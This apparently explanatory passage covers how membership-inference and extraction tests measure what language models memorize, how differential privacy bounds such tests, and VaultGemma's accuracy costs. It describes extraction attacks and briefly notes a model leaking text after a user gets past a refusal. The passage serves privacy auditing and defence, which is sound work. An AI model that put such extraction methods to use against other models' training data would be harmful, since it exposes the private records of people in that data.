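When the model had to produce 50 tokens exactly, it succeeded with only 0.74% of the candidates, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. Even that rate was an overestimate, because it came from a single control that turned out to have been in the training data. Longer matches are rarer but much better evidence, which supports the 50-token standard used in earlier extraction studies.

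The weakest part of the comparison is choosing the controls by date. Hayes and colleagues criticized membership studies for comparing older text with newer text, and the same objection applies here. If Wikipedia entries from 2024 are harder to predict because their subjects are new, the measured false-positive rate is too low and the true share of false positives is above 24%. The effect is probably modest for entries only a few years apart. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that in practice testers can only try to find good matches.

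### Why a negative result doesn't rule out a leak

A matched comparison limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorization, but not how often the tester misses it. A candidate passage that doesn't meet the standard may still have been memorized, because the model might reproduce it only after a different opening, in slightly different words, or after the user gets past a refusal.

Bad controls can also hide a leak. One of Cooper and colleagues' controls was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". The model had almost certainly seen the poem, so those quotations scored very high. Leaving them in would have raised the threshold for every candidate, and memorized passages could have fallen below it.

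Membership tests and canaries can both underestimate leaks, because a stronger method may find what a weaker one missed. A company that had tested its fine-tuned GPT-2 model in 2025 with the best method then available might have found 17.5% of the members and thought the other records fairly safe. Ilić and colleagues' method would have found 66.3% in the same model.

Conversely, strong evidence that a model memorized a passage doesn't always mean the model will output it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorized passages had a probability near 10⁻²¹, which was still higher than that of any passage in the later book once they had removed its quotations from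 older works. An attacker sampling a thousand times a second would need several times the age of the universe to get one of these low-probability passages.

### A limit that no test can exceed

Differential privacy offers what a negative test result can't, a mathematical limit on every possible test. The idea is to make training almost indifferent to any single record. Let M be a randomized training procedure, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

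Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε controls how much one record can change the result, and smaller values mean more privacy. The number δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails.

To see what this means for a membership test, let S be all the trained models for which the test would answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

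true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The table shows the limit for three values of ε when δ is negligible.

| ε | Most members a test can find at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 8 | Almost all | Almost all |

For ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows nearly any success rate at these levels. A company can truthfully advertise "differential privacy" even when its guarantee rules out very little, so a buyer should ask for the value of ε.

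Developers usually get the guarantee by changing how training adjusts the parameters. They calculate each example's adjustment, shrink any that are too large, and add random noise to the total. This keeps any single example from having much influence, and the noise hides the rest. The model can still learn patterns that appear in many examples because their adjustments add up.

The formula also lets an auditor catch mistakes in the software. Suppose a developer claims that ε = 2, but a membership test finds 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The limit is 7.4%, so if the result isn't due to chance, the claim is wrong and ε must be at least ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0. Auditors often plant canaries to run these tests. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) tested private fine-tuning on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, using canaries made with tokens that were in the model's vocabulary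 but didn't otherwise appear in the fine-tuning data.

The limit can also expose problems in a test. On data similar to the original training text, Marek and colleagues' shadow-model test had an average AUC of 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.78 with ε = 8, and 0.64 with ε = 0.1. But if ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the highest possible AUC is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), about 0.52. Either the guarantee didn't hold as stated, or the test was also detecting something other than the private training, such as a difference between the groups of records. A simpler test in the same study had an AUC of 0.51, within the limit.

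For that reason, their results are better evidence that differential privacy reduces leakage than that a serious risk remains at ε = 0.1. Their finding at ε = 8 is more worrying because it is consistent with the mathematics. When they trained only the model's last layer on chat dialogues, the AUC was still 0.98.

### What privacy costs

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Researchers were still using it to study the trade-offs of privacy in September 2026. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google used very large batches, averaging about 518,000 sequences per training step, to spread the noise over more examples.

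The developers ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of the training data. They found no memorization, even when they counted close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount.

This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. In general, ε for a group of records is the value for one record multiplied by the number of records. For a phone number that appears in seven sequences, ε therefore rises from 2 to 14, and e^ε is about 1.2 million. The formal guarantee then gives the number no meaningful protection, although the model may still not have memorized it.

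The privacy protection also made the model considerably worse. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. For the last row, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had each model write articles on scientific topics and used software to check the claims (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026).

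| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as an ordinary model from roughly five years earlier. General knowledge suffered most, which makes sense because training that prevents a model from memorizing one person's address also prevents it from memorizing an obscure chemist's birthplace if both appear in equally few documents.

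The result for science articles is especially poor because VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles. They appeared on Wikipedia after 2020, too late for GPT-2 to have trained on them. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models tend to replace facts they haven't learned with false ones instead of leaving them out.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 was trained for 15 rounds on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned a fact that appeared once per round. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per round, and with ε of 13 or less, it learned nothing even from 60. These thresholds are probably too pessimistic for a model like VaultGemma, which was trained on far more text in much larger batches and learned some general knowledge at ε = 2.

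A company can limit the drawbacks of differential privacy by starting with an ordinary model and using the technique only when it fine-tunes the model on its own records. The guarantee covers those records but not the original training data, which the model may already have memorized. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage a model's existing knowledge but made it harder to add new facts. They trained GPT-J, an open model from before 2022, on recent Wikipedia articles about AI. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 the share was 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning.
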